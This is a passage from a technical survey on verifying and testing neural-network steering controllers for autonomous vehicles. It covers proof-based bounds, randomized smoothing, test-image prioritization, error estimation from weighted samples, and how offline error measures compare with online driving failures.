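In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Parameshwaran and Wang reduced the number of inputs instead. They trained a network to compress 5,120-pixel driving images into eight numbers and rebuild the images from them. They then attached the rebuilding part to a steering network and verified the two as one network with eight inputs. For example, they required that images labelled between 0.1 and 0.4 always produce an output in that range.

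Two steering networks met all five such requirements on ordinary images, and each proof took less than a second. When the images had altered brightness or motion blur, 45 of 50 checks succeeded. One network failed the requirement above when brightness varied by only 20%. As with the runway generator, the proofs cover only rebuilt images, and a real camera image may contain details that eight numbers cannot represent.

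### Fog and darkness of every strength

A proof can also cover one realistic change at every strength. In *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher rendered the same view in the CARLA simulator in clear weather and, for example, in fog, and blended the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The only unknown is s, so the verification program has to bound one number instead of thousands of pixels. Ghalan and colleagues divided the range of s into 16 pieces and ran CROWN on each. They tested four steering networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, two for a highway and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. For each road, one network was trained only on clear images and the other on clear, fog, night and low-sun images. They preferred wide networks to deep ones because extra depth widened the bounds by a factor of 2.3 to 3.7 for the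 same number of neurons.

The tolerance follows from the lane. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side and drives at 32 km/h, and the calculation assumes that a steering error lasts 1.85 seconds. The formula used earlier for a car's sideways drift then gives a limit of 0.84 degrees at the front wheels. Because a single bad image hardly moves the car, Ghalan and colleagues averaged the change in steering along the road and compared this average with the limit. Each case took a few minutes on one graphics processor. They also drove every case in the simulator:

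| Training images | Road | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear only | Highway | Stayed in lane, proof | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof |
| All four conditions | Highway | Stayed in lane, proof | Stayed in lane, proof | Stayed in lane, proof |
| Clear only | Arterial | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof | Left lane, no proof |
| All four conditions | Arterial | Stayed in lane, no proof | Stayed in lane, no proof | Stayed in lane, proof |

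The proof results matched the drives in 10 of 12 cases, and no car with a proof left its lane. The match on the highway was partly to be expected, because Ghalan and colleagues chose the figure of 1.85 seconds from the steering errors at which cars there began to leave the lane. They used the same figure for the arterial road. In the other two cases, the car stayed in its lane but the proof failed, because it allows the fog or darkness to change strength from one point on the road to the next, which never happened in the drives.

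The method also showed that a weaker disturbance can change the steering more than a full-strength one, so a network can pass a check at full strength and still exceed the limit at a lower strength. For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, full low sun changed the average steering by 0.37 times the limit, but a blend at 60% strength changed it by 1.87 times the limit. In fog, the change was 0.69 times the limit at full strength and 1.01 times at 41%.

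Ghalan and colleagues suggest that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. But the cars apparently drove with the weather effect at full strength, where the average change was within the limit. More likely, there were large errors at particular places despite the low average, or the car drifted to positions that the captured images did not cover. A car can therefore fail even when the average change along the road is within the limit. The blends are also not rendered weather, so a network might respond differently to real fog of medium density.

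The proofs limit only how far the output can move from its value on the clear image. In low sun on the arterial road, the network with a proof used all 0.67 metres of spare room, to within rounding. It had already drifted up to 0.40 metres in clear weather.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a bound without any calculation inside the network. The tester adds random noise to the image many times, runs the original network f on each copy and uses the average output:

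g(x) = average of f(x + e)

where e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Moving the image slightly changes the mixture of noisy copies only a little, so the average cannot jump.

If the outputs of f always lie between a and b, five steps give the largest possible movement of g. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

1. Rescale the outputs to run from 0 to 1. The average becomes p = (g − a) / (b − a).
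2. Move the image by a distance r, and look for the network whose average rises most. This worst network outputs 1 on the noisy copies that the move makes relatively more likely, which are those furthest in the direction of the move, and 0 on the rest.
3. Let t be the noise in that direction, divided by σ. For the average before the move to equal p, the worst network must output 1 exactly when t > −Φ⁻¹(p).
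4. The move adds r/σ to t. The probability of an output of 1 therefore rises from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).
5. Return to the original scale.

The highest value that g can reach is

a + (b − a) × Φ(Φ⁻¹((g − a) / (b − a)) + r/σ)

The formula for the lowest value has −r/σ in place of +r/σ. If the steering angle lies between −25 and 25 degrees, g is 0 and r is 0.25σ, then p is 0.5, Φ(0.25) is 0.599, and the output can reach −25 + 50 × 0.599 = 4.9 degrees. If g is 20 instead, the output can rise only to 21.9 degrees but can fall to 17.4, because 20 is close to the upper end of the range.

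A smoothed classifier's guarantee holds only up to a certain distance from the input. For two classes, *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives this distance as σΦ⁻¹(s), where s is the share of noisy copies assigned to the predicted class. If the share is 90%, the class cannot change within 1.28σ. The bound on a steering angle applies at every distance, but it widens steadily with distance until it covers the whole range of angles.

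The bound widens quickly for large images because the distance r is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. DAVE's input has 39,600 values, so changing each by one brightness level gives a distance of 0.78 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Even with strong noise of σ = 0.25, r/σ is 3.1, and an output of 0 could reach 24.95 degrees. The formula is far more useful for changes confined to a few pixels.

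The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network f, whose output may still jump by 40 degrees after a tiny change. A car is therefore protected only if it steers by the smoothed output. The program must also estimate g from a limited number of copies. With 10,000 copies and a range of 50 degrees, the estimate is within 0.7 degrees of g with 95% confidence, by a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality). A car that processes 20 images a second would have to run the network 200,000 times a second.

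### The median as an alternative

The formula for the average requires known limits a and b, and rare extreme outputs can distort the average. Median smoothing, which *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes for continuous outputs, returns the middle value of the noisy outputs. The same argument about the worst network shows that when the input moves by r, the new median lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the old outputs. For r = 0.25σ these are the 40th and 60th percentiles, and for r = σ the 16th and 84th.

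Suppose 95% of the noisy outputs lie between 2 and 4 and the rest are near 1,000. The average is about 53, but the median and its bounds for r = 0.25σ stay between 2 and 4.

The median can move a long way when the outputs form two groups. At a fork where 48% of the noisy outputs are −20 degrees and 52% are +20, the median is +20 but the 40th percentile is −20. The bound is wide, and correctly so, because a small change could send the car down the other road. Using the average instead would give 0.8 degrees, which would steer the car between the two roads.

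### Tighter bounds from variance and slope

The bound of 4.9 degrees assumes a network that jumps between −25 and 25 degrees. If the noisy outputs vary by only a few degrees, this is far too pessimistic. Zhang and Frank, who presented their method in July 2026, therefore also use the variance C of the noisy outputs and the steepness G of the smoothed output, which is the length of its gradient. With the variance alone, the largest movement is

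√C × √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1)

With both, it is

√(C − σ²G²) × √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + r × G

If the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 2 degrees and r is again 0.25σ, the first formula gives 0.51 degrees. If the smoothed output also changes by at most 1 degree over a distance of σ near the image (σG = 1), the second gives 0.33 degrees. Another version includes the average and the limits of the output range.

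Zhang and Frank compared this full version with α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme outputs before averaging. They measured how far an image could move before the bound reached a fixed tolerance:

| Task | Tolerance | α-smoothing | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation of a handwritten digit | 10 degrees | 0.120 | 0.210 |
| Age from a photograph | 6 years | 0.817 | 2.152 |

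The certified distance grew by a factor of 1.76 for rotation and 2.6 for age. The new distance for age is about 5 brightness levels per value when spread evenly over a photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 2 for α-smoothing. The new method's guarantee limits the change in the smoothed output, which is the one in use, whereas α-smoothing limits the distance from the original network's output.

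The larger distances come with larger errors. The new method did best with very strong noise, σ = 0.75. Among digits with a certified distance of at least 0.05, its average error was 4.4 degrees, compared with 3.6 for α-smoothing.

The "certified" distance is also only an estimate. Zhang and Frank estimate the variance and steepness from random samples, using a statistical approximation that is not strictly valid for any finite number of samples. When they attacked 100 digits, two attacks moved the output beyond the tolerance within the certified distance, one of them at 39% of that distance, which they attribute to estimation error. The attacks that succeeded within the search limit needed on average 3.4 times the certified distance, so most of the bounds were cautious.

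### Smoothing without a proof

Smoothing may also help in practice where nobody has calculated a bound. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (March 2026), Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested it on Trajectron++ and ADAPT, two networks that predict where another vehicle will go. The attacker drives that vehicle and deviates slightly from its normal path to cause a wrong prediction. The researchers averaged the predictions for 20 noisy copies of the observed path, adding noise to either its positions or its control inputs, such as acceleration.

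The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual positions, in metres, for the setting that worked most consistently for each network. The attack may shift the observed path by up to 1 metre. L-GAP comes from a driving simulator and rounD from German roundabouts.

| Network and dataset | Original, no attack | Original, attack | Smoothed, no attack | Smoothed, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
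| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 2.057 | 0.471 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 6.335 | 0.341 | 2.708 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 2.952 | 1.164 | 1.428 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.747 | 0.494 | 0.569 |

Smoothing more than halved the error under attack in two of the four cases and barely changed it in one. Schumann and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy without an attack as marginal at most, but for Trajectron++ on rounD that error almost tripled. Other settings made predictions worse under attack. For example, strong noise on the control inputs raised Trajectron++'s error from 6.3 to 10.1 metres.

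These figures come from particular attacks and are not proven limits. A different attack could cause larger errors, especially one designed for the smoothed network. Schumann and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether certified bounds would be tight enough for trajectories.

### A stable output can still be wrong

If a network steers 10 degrees too far on the original image, and a proof shows that its output can move by at most 2 degrees on any permitted image, then its error on every permitted image is between 8 and 12 degrees, provided the correct angle stays the same. These limits depend on a trustworthy label for the original image, and they cover only images close to labelled ones.

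*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) extends the idea to every input of interest. Its method, Tiler, divides the possible states of the world, such as a camera's sideways offset and viewing angle, into small tiles. For each tile, it calculates the range of correct answers and a set of inputs that contains every image the camera could record there. It then calculates the range of the network's outputs on that set. If the correct offset in a tile lies between 2.0 and 2.2 metres and the output lies between 1.9 and 2.5 metres, the error cannot exceed 0.5 metres.

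This requires an exact description of how each state produces an image. A program can supply one for a simple simulated scene, but nobody has one for a real road with its traffic, weather and worn markings.

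## Choosing which inputs to label and estimating the error

No program can supply the correct outputs for test images of real roads, so people have to label them. A tester with 5,000 new images may be able to pay for only 200 labels.

The choice of which 200 images to label depends on the tester's aim. Improving the network requires as many failures as possible, but estimating its average error requires a sample that represents all 5,000 images, most of which may be easy. If the network fails on 200 images and the tester labels exactly those, the tester has found every failure but would wrongly conclude from the sample that the network always fails.

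### Scores that need class probabilities

DeepGini is a popular way to find a classifier's failures. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, rank images by how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities over the classes. The score is the Gini impurity:

score = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Probabilities of 0.82, 0.11 and 0.07 give a score of 0.31, and three equal probabilities give the maximum of 0.67. The tester labels the images with the highest scores first. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) repeated the comparison with 32,200 trained classifiers. DeepGini again did better than coverage and surprise measures, but entropy and even the highest class probability alone worked just as well as DeepGini.

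DeepGini and entropy cannot rank images for a steering network, because the network has only one output, z. Applying softmax to it gives exp(z) / exp(z) = 1, so both scores are 0 for every image. Sorting the angles into classes afterwards does not help, because it produces no probabilities.

### Variance over repeated runs

One substitute uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random neurons so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Programs normally stop doing this once training ends. To measure uncertainty, the tester leaves it on:

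1. Run the network on an image with some neurons switched off at random, and record the output.
2. Repeat this T times, each time with a new random choice of neurons.
3. Calculate the variance of the T outputs.
4. Label the images with the highest variance first.

The variance is the average of the squared outputs minus the square of their average:

variance = (1/T) × Σ ŷₜ² − ((1/T) × Σ ŷₜ)²

Here are five runs on each of three invented images, with angles in degrees:

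| Image | Five predicted angles | Average | Variance | Label | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 11, 9, 13 | 11 | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| B | −6, 14, 3, 20, −1 | 6 | 92.4 | 8 | −2 |
| C | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2 | 0.02 | 25 | −23 |

For image A, the squares average 123 and the square of the average is 121, which leaves a variance of 2. The tester would label B first and C last, although C has by far the largest error. The average squared error over the runs has two parts:

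average squared error = variance + (average output − label)²

For C, this is 0.02 + 529. Dropout measures only the variance, so it misses errors that the network makes consistently, such as treating a certain kind of bend as a straight road.

### Ensembles, predicted variance and surprise

An ensemble is a group of networks that the tester trains separately from different random starting weights. The variance of their outputs can replace the dropout variance in the same formula. Each member needs its own training run, but a tester who has already trained 20 copies for mutation testing can reuse them. An ensemble also misses image C if every copy learned the same error from the training data.

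A network can also learn to predict its own variance. The developer adds a second output, σ², and trains the network to minimise

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term is large when σ is too small for the error. The second grows with σ, which discourages the network from predicting a huge variance for every image. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. For an error of 6 degrees, the loss is 5.2 when σ is 2, 2.3 when σ is 6 and 3.0 when σ is 20.

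Predicting the variance helps at the fork described earlier, where half the drivers steered to −0.4 and half to +0.4. The loss is lowest for an output of 0 and a σ of 0.4, so the predicted variance marks the image as uncertain. Dropout runs, however, might all return values near 0 and have almost no variance. Uncertainty can come from noise in the data or from a lack of training data. Byun and colleagues do not separate the two, because that requires a network built to predict them as outputs. A predicted variance is suited to noise, but on an unfamiliar image it may be as wrong as the predicted angle. The developer also cannot add it to a finished network without more training.

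Likelihood-based and Mahalanobis surprise, described earlier, also work without classes. In rare cases the likelihood calculation fails numerically, and Weiss and Tonella's program then returns a surprise of 0. Surprise values can be negative, as they were for Chauffeur, so an image whose calculation failed could be chosen first for labelling.

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) also tries the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. This error is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and it tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. It doesn't depend on the steering network, so the images are ranked the same way for two steering networks even if one fails in tunnels and the other in rain.

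### Dropout variance on TaxiNet

Byun and colleagues tested dropout variance on two TaxiNet networks, MobileNet and SimpleNet, after training both on 40,000 simulated images. They counted an output as a failure if its error exceeded 0.25, and checked how early the failures appeared in the ranking.

Their efficacy score compares the ranking with a perfect one. Suppose 5 of 20 images fail. After each image, the tester notes the number of failures found so far, then adds up the 20 numbers. A perfect ranking puts the failures first and gives 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 16 × 5 = 90. A ranking with a sum of 83 scores 83 / 90, or 92.2%. A random order has an average sum of 52.5, so the baseline in this example is 58% rather than 0.

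For a large test set in which a share p of the images fail, a random order scores about 1 / (2 − p). The table includes this baseline, which the paper does not report:

| Network | Failing images | Random order | 10 dropout runs | 100 dropout runs | Softmax | Distance-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.27% | 51 | 82.84 | 86.16 | – | – |
| SimpleNet | 9.47% | 52 | 74.91 | 77.56 | – | – |

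The last two columns are blank because both methods need classes. With 100 runs, the average failing image was about 15% of the way down the list for MobileNet and 26% for SimpleNet, compared with 50% in a random order. Dropout variance is useful, but a tester who labels only the top few percent will miss many failures. Using 100 runs instead of 10 takes ten times as much computing for a gain of about three points, which may be worthwhile where labels are expensive.

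The ranking worked less well for SimpleNet, which is the less accurate network and so needs testing more. This may be partly because SimpleNet has only one dropout layer, near the end, while the theory that Byun and colleagues cite assumes dropout before every layer of weights. With dropout only near the end, the variance cannot reflect uncertainty in the earlier layers, which process the image.

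One high-variance image shows a runway intersection with no visible centre line. The simulator can supply the line's position, but a person labelling a real photograph might not know where it should be, so the images that most need labels may also be the hardest to label.

Byun and colleagues then retrained the networks with 400 additional images from the test set. With random images, 0.95% of SimpleNet's outputs were still failures. With the highest-variance images, the share was 0.29% for 10 dropout runs and 0.44% for 100. For MobileNet, all three shares were between 0.11% and 0.16%. They did not repeat the training enough times to test these differences statistically, so the results are preliminary.

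### Correcting a sample chosen for its failures

A sample that over-represents failures can still give a good estimate of the average error if the tester knows by how much. Suppose a network is off by 2 degrees on 900 images and by 10 degrees on another 100. The true MSE is (900 × 4 + 100 × 100) / 1,000 = 13.6.

Now suppose an uncertainty score picks out the 100 hard images, and the tester makes each of them nine times as likely to be drawn as an easy one. Twenty draws then produce about ten images of each kind. The plain average of their squared errors is (10 × 4 + 10 × 100) / 20 = 52, almost four times the true MSE.

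To correct this, the tester divides each squared error by the image's chance of selection:

estimated MSE = (1 / (n × N)) × Σ eᵢ² / πᵢ

Here n is the number of draws, N is the number of images in the whole set, eᵢ is the error on image i, and πᵢ is its chance of selection in each draw. That chance is 1/1,800 for an easy image and 1/200 for a hard one, so the estimate is

(10 × 4 × 1,800 + 10 × 100 × 200) / (20 × 1,000) = 13.6

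In this example, the method finds more hard images than random sampling and estimates the error more precisely. With 20 labels, random sampling would find about two hard images instead of ten, and its estimate would have a standard error of 6.4 instead of 1.4. It would need about 400 labels to reach a standard error of 1.4.

The benefit depends on how well the uncertainty score identifies images with large errors. Suppose one of the images that look easy has an error of 30 degrees, like image C above. The true MSE rises only to 14.5. But if the tester draws that image, it adds 900 × 1,800 / 20,000 = 81 to the estimate, bringing it to about 94. The formula is still unbiased, so it is right on average over many samples, but a tester normally has only one sample.

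The same formula can estimate the share of outputs whose error exceeds a tolerance. The tester replaces each squared error with 1 if the error exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise. In the example with a tolerance of 5 degrees, this gives the correct share of 10%. Either estimate applies only to the collection of images that the tester sampled from, so if that collection contains no snow, the estimate gives no information about errors in snow.

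### Four approaches to sampling

Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, try to make the sample so representative that it needs no correction. Their method, cross-entropy sampling, works as follows:

1. Divide the output range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into sections, and calculate what share of all the images falls into each.
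2. Draw a few images at random.
3. Add the images that bring the sample's shares closest to those of the whole set.

The measure of closeness is −Σ p log q, where p is a section's share of the whole set and q is its share of the sample. If 90% of all images fall into one section and 10% into another, a sample split equally between them scores 0.69, while a sample with the correct shares scores 0.33, the lowest possible value. The method does not use classes, but on classifiers Li and colleagues needed about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

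*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a sampling method that looks for failures and corrects the error estimate for this by accounting for each image's chance of selection. It draws the first image at random. Once the sample contains an image whose uncertainty or surprise score exceeds a threshold, each later draw has an 80% chance of favouring images with high scores. All other draws are random, which keeps the search from getting stuck in one group of images. The original method works only for classifiers, on which it found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods.

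PACE groups similar images into clusters and labels representatives of each. *DeepSample* (Guerriero et al.) points out that this does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

DeepSample extends DeepEST to continuous outputs and adds five methods. The simplest, SUPS, selects each image with probability proportional to its surprise or reconstruction error, then applies the correction formula above. Another, SSRS, divides the images into ten groups by score and draws more images from groups that are large or have widely varying scores. It then averages the groups' errors, weighting each group by its size.

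### Finding steering errors and estimating them

Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods. Five need softmax scores: DeepGini, entropy, distance-based surprise, and two methods for choosing retraining images. Zhang and colleagues dropped these five for steering instead of adapting them. None of the 15 uses dropout variance, an ensemble or a predicted variance, so the study does not show how well these substitutes for softmax scores work on steering.

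Zhang and colleagues ran eight steering tests. Four tests used different networks on the original Udacity test images. The other four used one of those networks, Epoch, on mixed sets, in which half the images were corrupted, attacked, taken from another dataset or chosen to include more sharp turns. The table gives averages over the eight tests for seven of the ten remaining methods. The failure counts are averages over 11 tolerances, and the samples contain 125 images on average. The estimation error is in percentage points of the networks' "accuracy".

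| Method | Failures found | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 66.1 | 20.0 |
| k-multisection coverage | 52.2 | 13.4 |
| Cross-entropy sampling | 49.8 | 10.0 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 45.3 | 6.9 |
| DeepEST | 38.9 | 1.9 |
| Random | 38.3 | 1.6 |
| PACE | 36.3 | 2.4 |

The methods that found the most failures gave the worst estimates, as expected from the example with 1,000 images. On the original images, the sample that neuron coverage selected for the Epoch network had almost ten times the network's true error.

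Zhang and colleagues recommend neuron coverage for finding steering failures, which is surprising because it has performed poorly at generating tests. Part of its lead comes from the set with attacked images, where it averaged 122 failures in 125 images, probably because it selected almost only attacked ones. Without that set, it still leads random selection by 58 to 36. However, five of the eight tests used the Epoch network, and Tian and colleagues found that Epoch's coverage rises with the steering angle. Neuron coverage may therefore have selected sharp turns, where errors are often larger. On one of the other three networks, it found fewer failures than random selection.

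Random selection gave the best estimates, but they were less precise than the figure of 1.6 points makes them seem. Epoch's "accuracy" on the original images is 98.41%, so the error to estimate is only 1.59 points. Random selection's estimates were off by 1.22 points on average, which is 77% of that error.

The failure counts also cast doubt on whether this "accuracy" is 1 − RMSE. That definition would put Epoch's RMSE below 1 degree, but the 27.3 failures in Epoch's random samples are possible only if the average error was at least 3.5 degrees. If the figure is 1 − MSE instead, the RMSE is 0.126, or 7.2 degrees, which is consistent with the counts.

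The study is probably also unfair to DeepEST. Zhang and colleagues report that its estimates of classifiers' accuracy are off by an average of 22.7 points. In one test, a digit classifier failed on 38 of the 125 selected images, or 30.4%, while its true failure rate was 5.1%. The difference of 25.3 points almost matches the reported estimation error of 25.6. Zhang and colleagues therefore seem to have used the plain average of the sample and left out the correction that DeepEST relies on.

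Guerriero and colleagues did apply the corrections in *DeepSample*. They drew 200 of the 5,614 Udacity test images for each of two steering networks and repeated this 30 times. The table shows the average number of errors of at least 12.5 degrees that each method found, using likelihood-based surprise where the method needs a score:

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.7 | 9.8 |
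| Cross-entropy sampling | 18.9 | 10.3 |
| DeepEST | 28.9 | 26.1 |
| SSRS | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| SUPS | 32.7 | 31.9 |

If the degrees come from multiplying the labels by 25, the limit of 12.5 degrees is actually about 29 degrees at the steering wheel. Either way, SUPS found about twice as many large errors as random sampling for the first network and three times as many for the second. When it used reconstruction error instead of surprise, SUPS found only 18 or 19 large errors for the first network and 11 or 12 for the second, little better than chance, so images that are hard to reconstruct are apparently not much more likely to cause large steering errors.

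SUPS achieved this without losing precision. On the second network, its typical error was 0.4 points of 1 − MSE when estimating a quantity of 8.2 points, while DeepEST's was 3.9 points, almost half of that quantity. For a tester who has both aims and a single labelling budget, SUPS with likelihood-based surprise is the best supported choice here, although the evidence comes from only two networks and one set of images.

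The two studies disagree about cross-entropy sampling. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, its average estimation error on the original Udacity images was 6.1 points, against 1.1 for random selection. In *DeepSample*, it ranked among the three most precise methods for steering more often than any other method, although the paper's text states that it never ranked among them. Both studies used the same 5,614 images and included a network with 2,116,983 weights, so their results probably differ because they trained the networks or programmed the method differently.

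## From single-image errors to driving failures

A steering network's average error on stored images does not show whether the car will stay in its lane, even when that error is estimated precisely. Offline testing runs the network on stored images, so its outputs do not affect which images it receives next. In online testing, the network steers a simulated or real car, and each output changes the images that follow.

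### How an output changes the next image

When a car's front wheels point at an angle e to its body, the car follows a curve. Its heading changes by tan(e) / L radians per metre travelled, where L is the wheelbase in metres. At 50 km/h with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, an error of 1 degree at the road wheels turns the car by about 0.26 degrees in a twentieth of a second. The camera turns with the car, so the next image shows the road from a slightly different direction.

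If nothing corrects the error, the sideways drift follows the formula used earlier, here with the error measured at the road wheels instead of the steering wheel:

d ≈ s² × tan(e) / (2L)

After s = 30 metres, a constant error of 1 degree moves the car 900 × 0.01746 / 5.4 = 2.9 metres sideways, which takes it out of its lane.

The order of the errors matters as much as their size. In the table, the car drives 30 metres at 50 km/h with 20 images a second, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is 1 degree in every row:

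| Steering error | Sideways drift |
|---|---|
| 1 degree to the left throughout | 2.9 m |
| 1 degree to the left for 15 m, then 1 degree to the right for 15 m | 1.5 m |
| 1 degree to the left and right on alternate images | 0.07 m |

In the middle row, the signed errors add up to zero and the car ends up pointing in the right direction but 1.5 metres off its path. The sum of the signed steering errors therefore measures the error in heading, not in position. This may be one reason the summed errors that Codevilla and colleagues tried were no better than plain MAE.

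A network can also correct its own errors. As the car drifts left, the images show it further left, and a network that has learned to recover steers back. Suppose a network always steers 1 degree too far to the left, but also steers 2 degrees to the right for every metre the car is left of the lane centre. The two effects cancel when the car is 0.5 metres left of the centre, and the car stays there if the network straightens it smoothly. A second network with the same error but no ability to recover drifts out of the lane. On stored images of a car in the middle of the lane, both networks have an MAE of 1 degree.

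Drifting can also increase the error, because the further the car is from the lane centre, the less the images resemble those that a careful human driver recorded.

None of this applies to a network whose output doesn't control anything. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* gives the example of a network that only warns the driver, for which offline testing should be enough. The same reasoning applies to the gaze and key-point networks, since their outputs do not move the camera.

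### Offline and online verdicts on the same scenarios

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* reported in 2019 that offline testing missed many failures that appeared when the network drove. The 2021 study extended the comparison to Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three entries from the Udacity challenge. All three were trained on Udacity's real images, and the researchers tested them in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator.

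A scenario in this study sets 32 attributes, such as the road's shape, the weather and the car's speed. The researchers generated 90 scenarios that together include every pair of attribute values. They tested each network on each scenario in two ways:

1. Offline, the simulator's own autopilot drove the road, and the network predicted a steering angle for each recorded image. The network failed if its MAE was 0.1 or more on the scale of the Udacity labels.
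2. Online, the network steered the car itself. It failed if the car strayed more than about 1 metre from the lane centre.

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Verdicts differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

Offline testing detected 36 of Autumn's 76 online failures, 23 of Komanda's 76 and 15 of Chauffeur's 72. In one scenario, the error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. The rank correlation between the MAE and the car's largest distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three networks.

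The researchers also conclude that large offline errors always led to safety violations. In the table, 74 of the 76 offline failures were also online failures, and in the other two the car only just stayed within the limit, on a short road. However, the networks failed online in 83% of all scenarios, so even a random selection would have contained mostly online failures.

A single online test took up to 20 or 30 minutes, so the researchers looked for conditions under which an offline test would give the same verdict and could replace it. They used a program that learns rules such as "if the road is curved, the verdicts differ". No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. For Autumn, the verdicts differed in about 95% of scenarios with curved roads, where a tester most needs a reliable verdict.

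### Was the offline limit too generous?

The number of disagreements depends on the two limits. The researchers chose the offline limit to match a sideways drift of 1 metre. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and an error lasting 2.7 seconds, during which the car covers 22.5 metres. This gives a limit of 2.5 degrees, or 0.1 on the label scale.

That figure fits a car that drives in a straight line 2.5 degrees off its intended direction. However, a constant steering error makes the car follow a curve. If the 2.5 degrees are at the road wheels and the wheelbase is 2.7 metres, the drift is 4.1 metres, and an error of 0.6 degrees is enough to cause 1 metre of drift. The offline limit would then be four times too high, which would explain some of the failures that offline testing missed.

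A stricter limit does not solve the problem. The researchers report that halving the limit to 0.05 did not change their conclusions. An error of 0.6 degrees corresponds to 0.024 on their scale, but even Autumn, the most accurate network, had an MAE of 0.034 on Udacity's real test images. With a limit of 0.024, nearly every scenario would probably fail offline, including those where the car stayed in its lane.

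These figures also depend on reading a label of 1 as 25 degrees, which is doubtful. If PreScan received angles converted in this way, the simulated wheels turned by the wrong amount, and the conversion rather than the networks may have caused some of the online failures.

### Looking at the moments before a failure

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated the 2019 comparison and reached a different conclusion. They identified two weaknesses in how the original study measured offline errors.

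One reason offline testing can miss a driving failure is that the MAE averages the error over the whole scenario. Suppose a one-minute drive produces 1,200 images. The network has an error of 0.5 for two seconds, which takes the car off the road, and an error of 0.03 on all other images. The MAE is 0.046, so the network passes the offline test by a wide margin.

The autopilot and the network also follow different paths. When the network is about to leave the lane, its camera shows the road from near the lane's edge, while the autopilot's camera still shows it from the middle. The offline test therefore never includes the images on which the network failed.

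Stocco and colleagues instead examined only the images the network received shortly before a failure. For each one, they searched the training data for the most similar image and used its label as the correct angle. For both a simulated car and a small radio-controlled one, the offline and online verdicts mostly agreed, with few missed failures and few false alarms. Offline errors built up in most of the image sequences that led to a failure.

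This shows that the failures usually involve measurable errors on individual images, which averaging over a scenario can hide. Online testing is still necessary, because the tester has to run it to find out where the failure occurred and which images preceded it. The method also needs training images in which the car is similarly far off centre. Otherwise, the correct steering angle for the most similar image may be different.

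### Stored images that test recovery

A tester can make offline tests more informative by including images of a car that is off its path. Codevilla and colleagues tried this with the driving networks they trained in CARLA. In some recordings, they disturbed the steering so that the automated expert had to recover. They also recorded images from two side cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right. They then measured how strongly the mean squared error (MSE) on each set of images correlated with the share of trips that the networks completed:

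| Test images | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|
| Front camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Front camera, disturbed steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras | 0.77 |

Changing the images helped more than changing the error measure, which raised the correlation from 0.39 to at most 0.65. This fits the example of the two networks with an MAE of 1 degree, since only images taken from an off-centre position can show which of them would recover. The tester needs labels for the side-camera images, but can't use the driver's steering angle directly because the driver chose it for the front view.

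In a town that was not in the training data, two of these networks had the same MSE of 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. The network that completed 4% was trained only on front-camera images of undisturbed driving.

The choice of measure still matters when a developer picks a network. Codevilla and colleagues compared networks that differed in one training option, such as the amount of data. The network that scored best under the relative rule, which allows larger errors in sharper turns, also drove best in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for the network with the lowest MSE.

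One can also compare paths instead of steering angles. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) runs a simple model of a moving car on the predicted steering, throttle and braking, then on the recorded ones, and measures the distance between the two paths. This distance tracked success in online driving better than errors in steering or acceleration alone. Like the drift formula, it distinguishes a steady error from one that alternates between left and right.

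### Searching for roads on which the car leaves its lane

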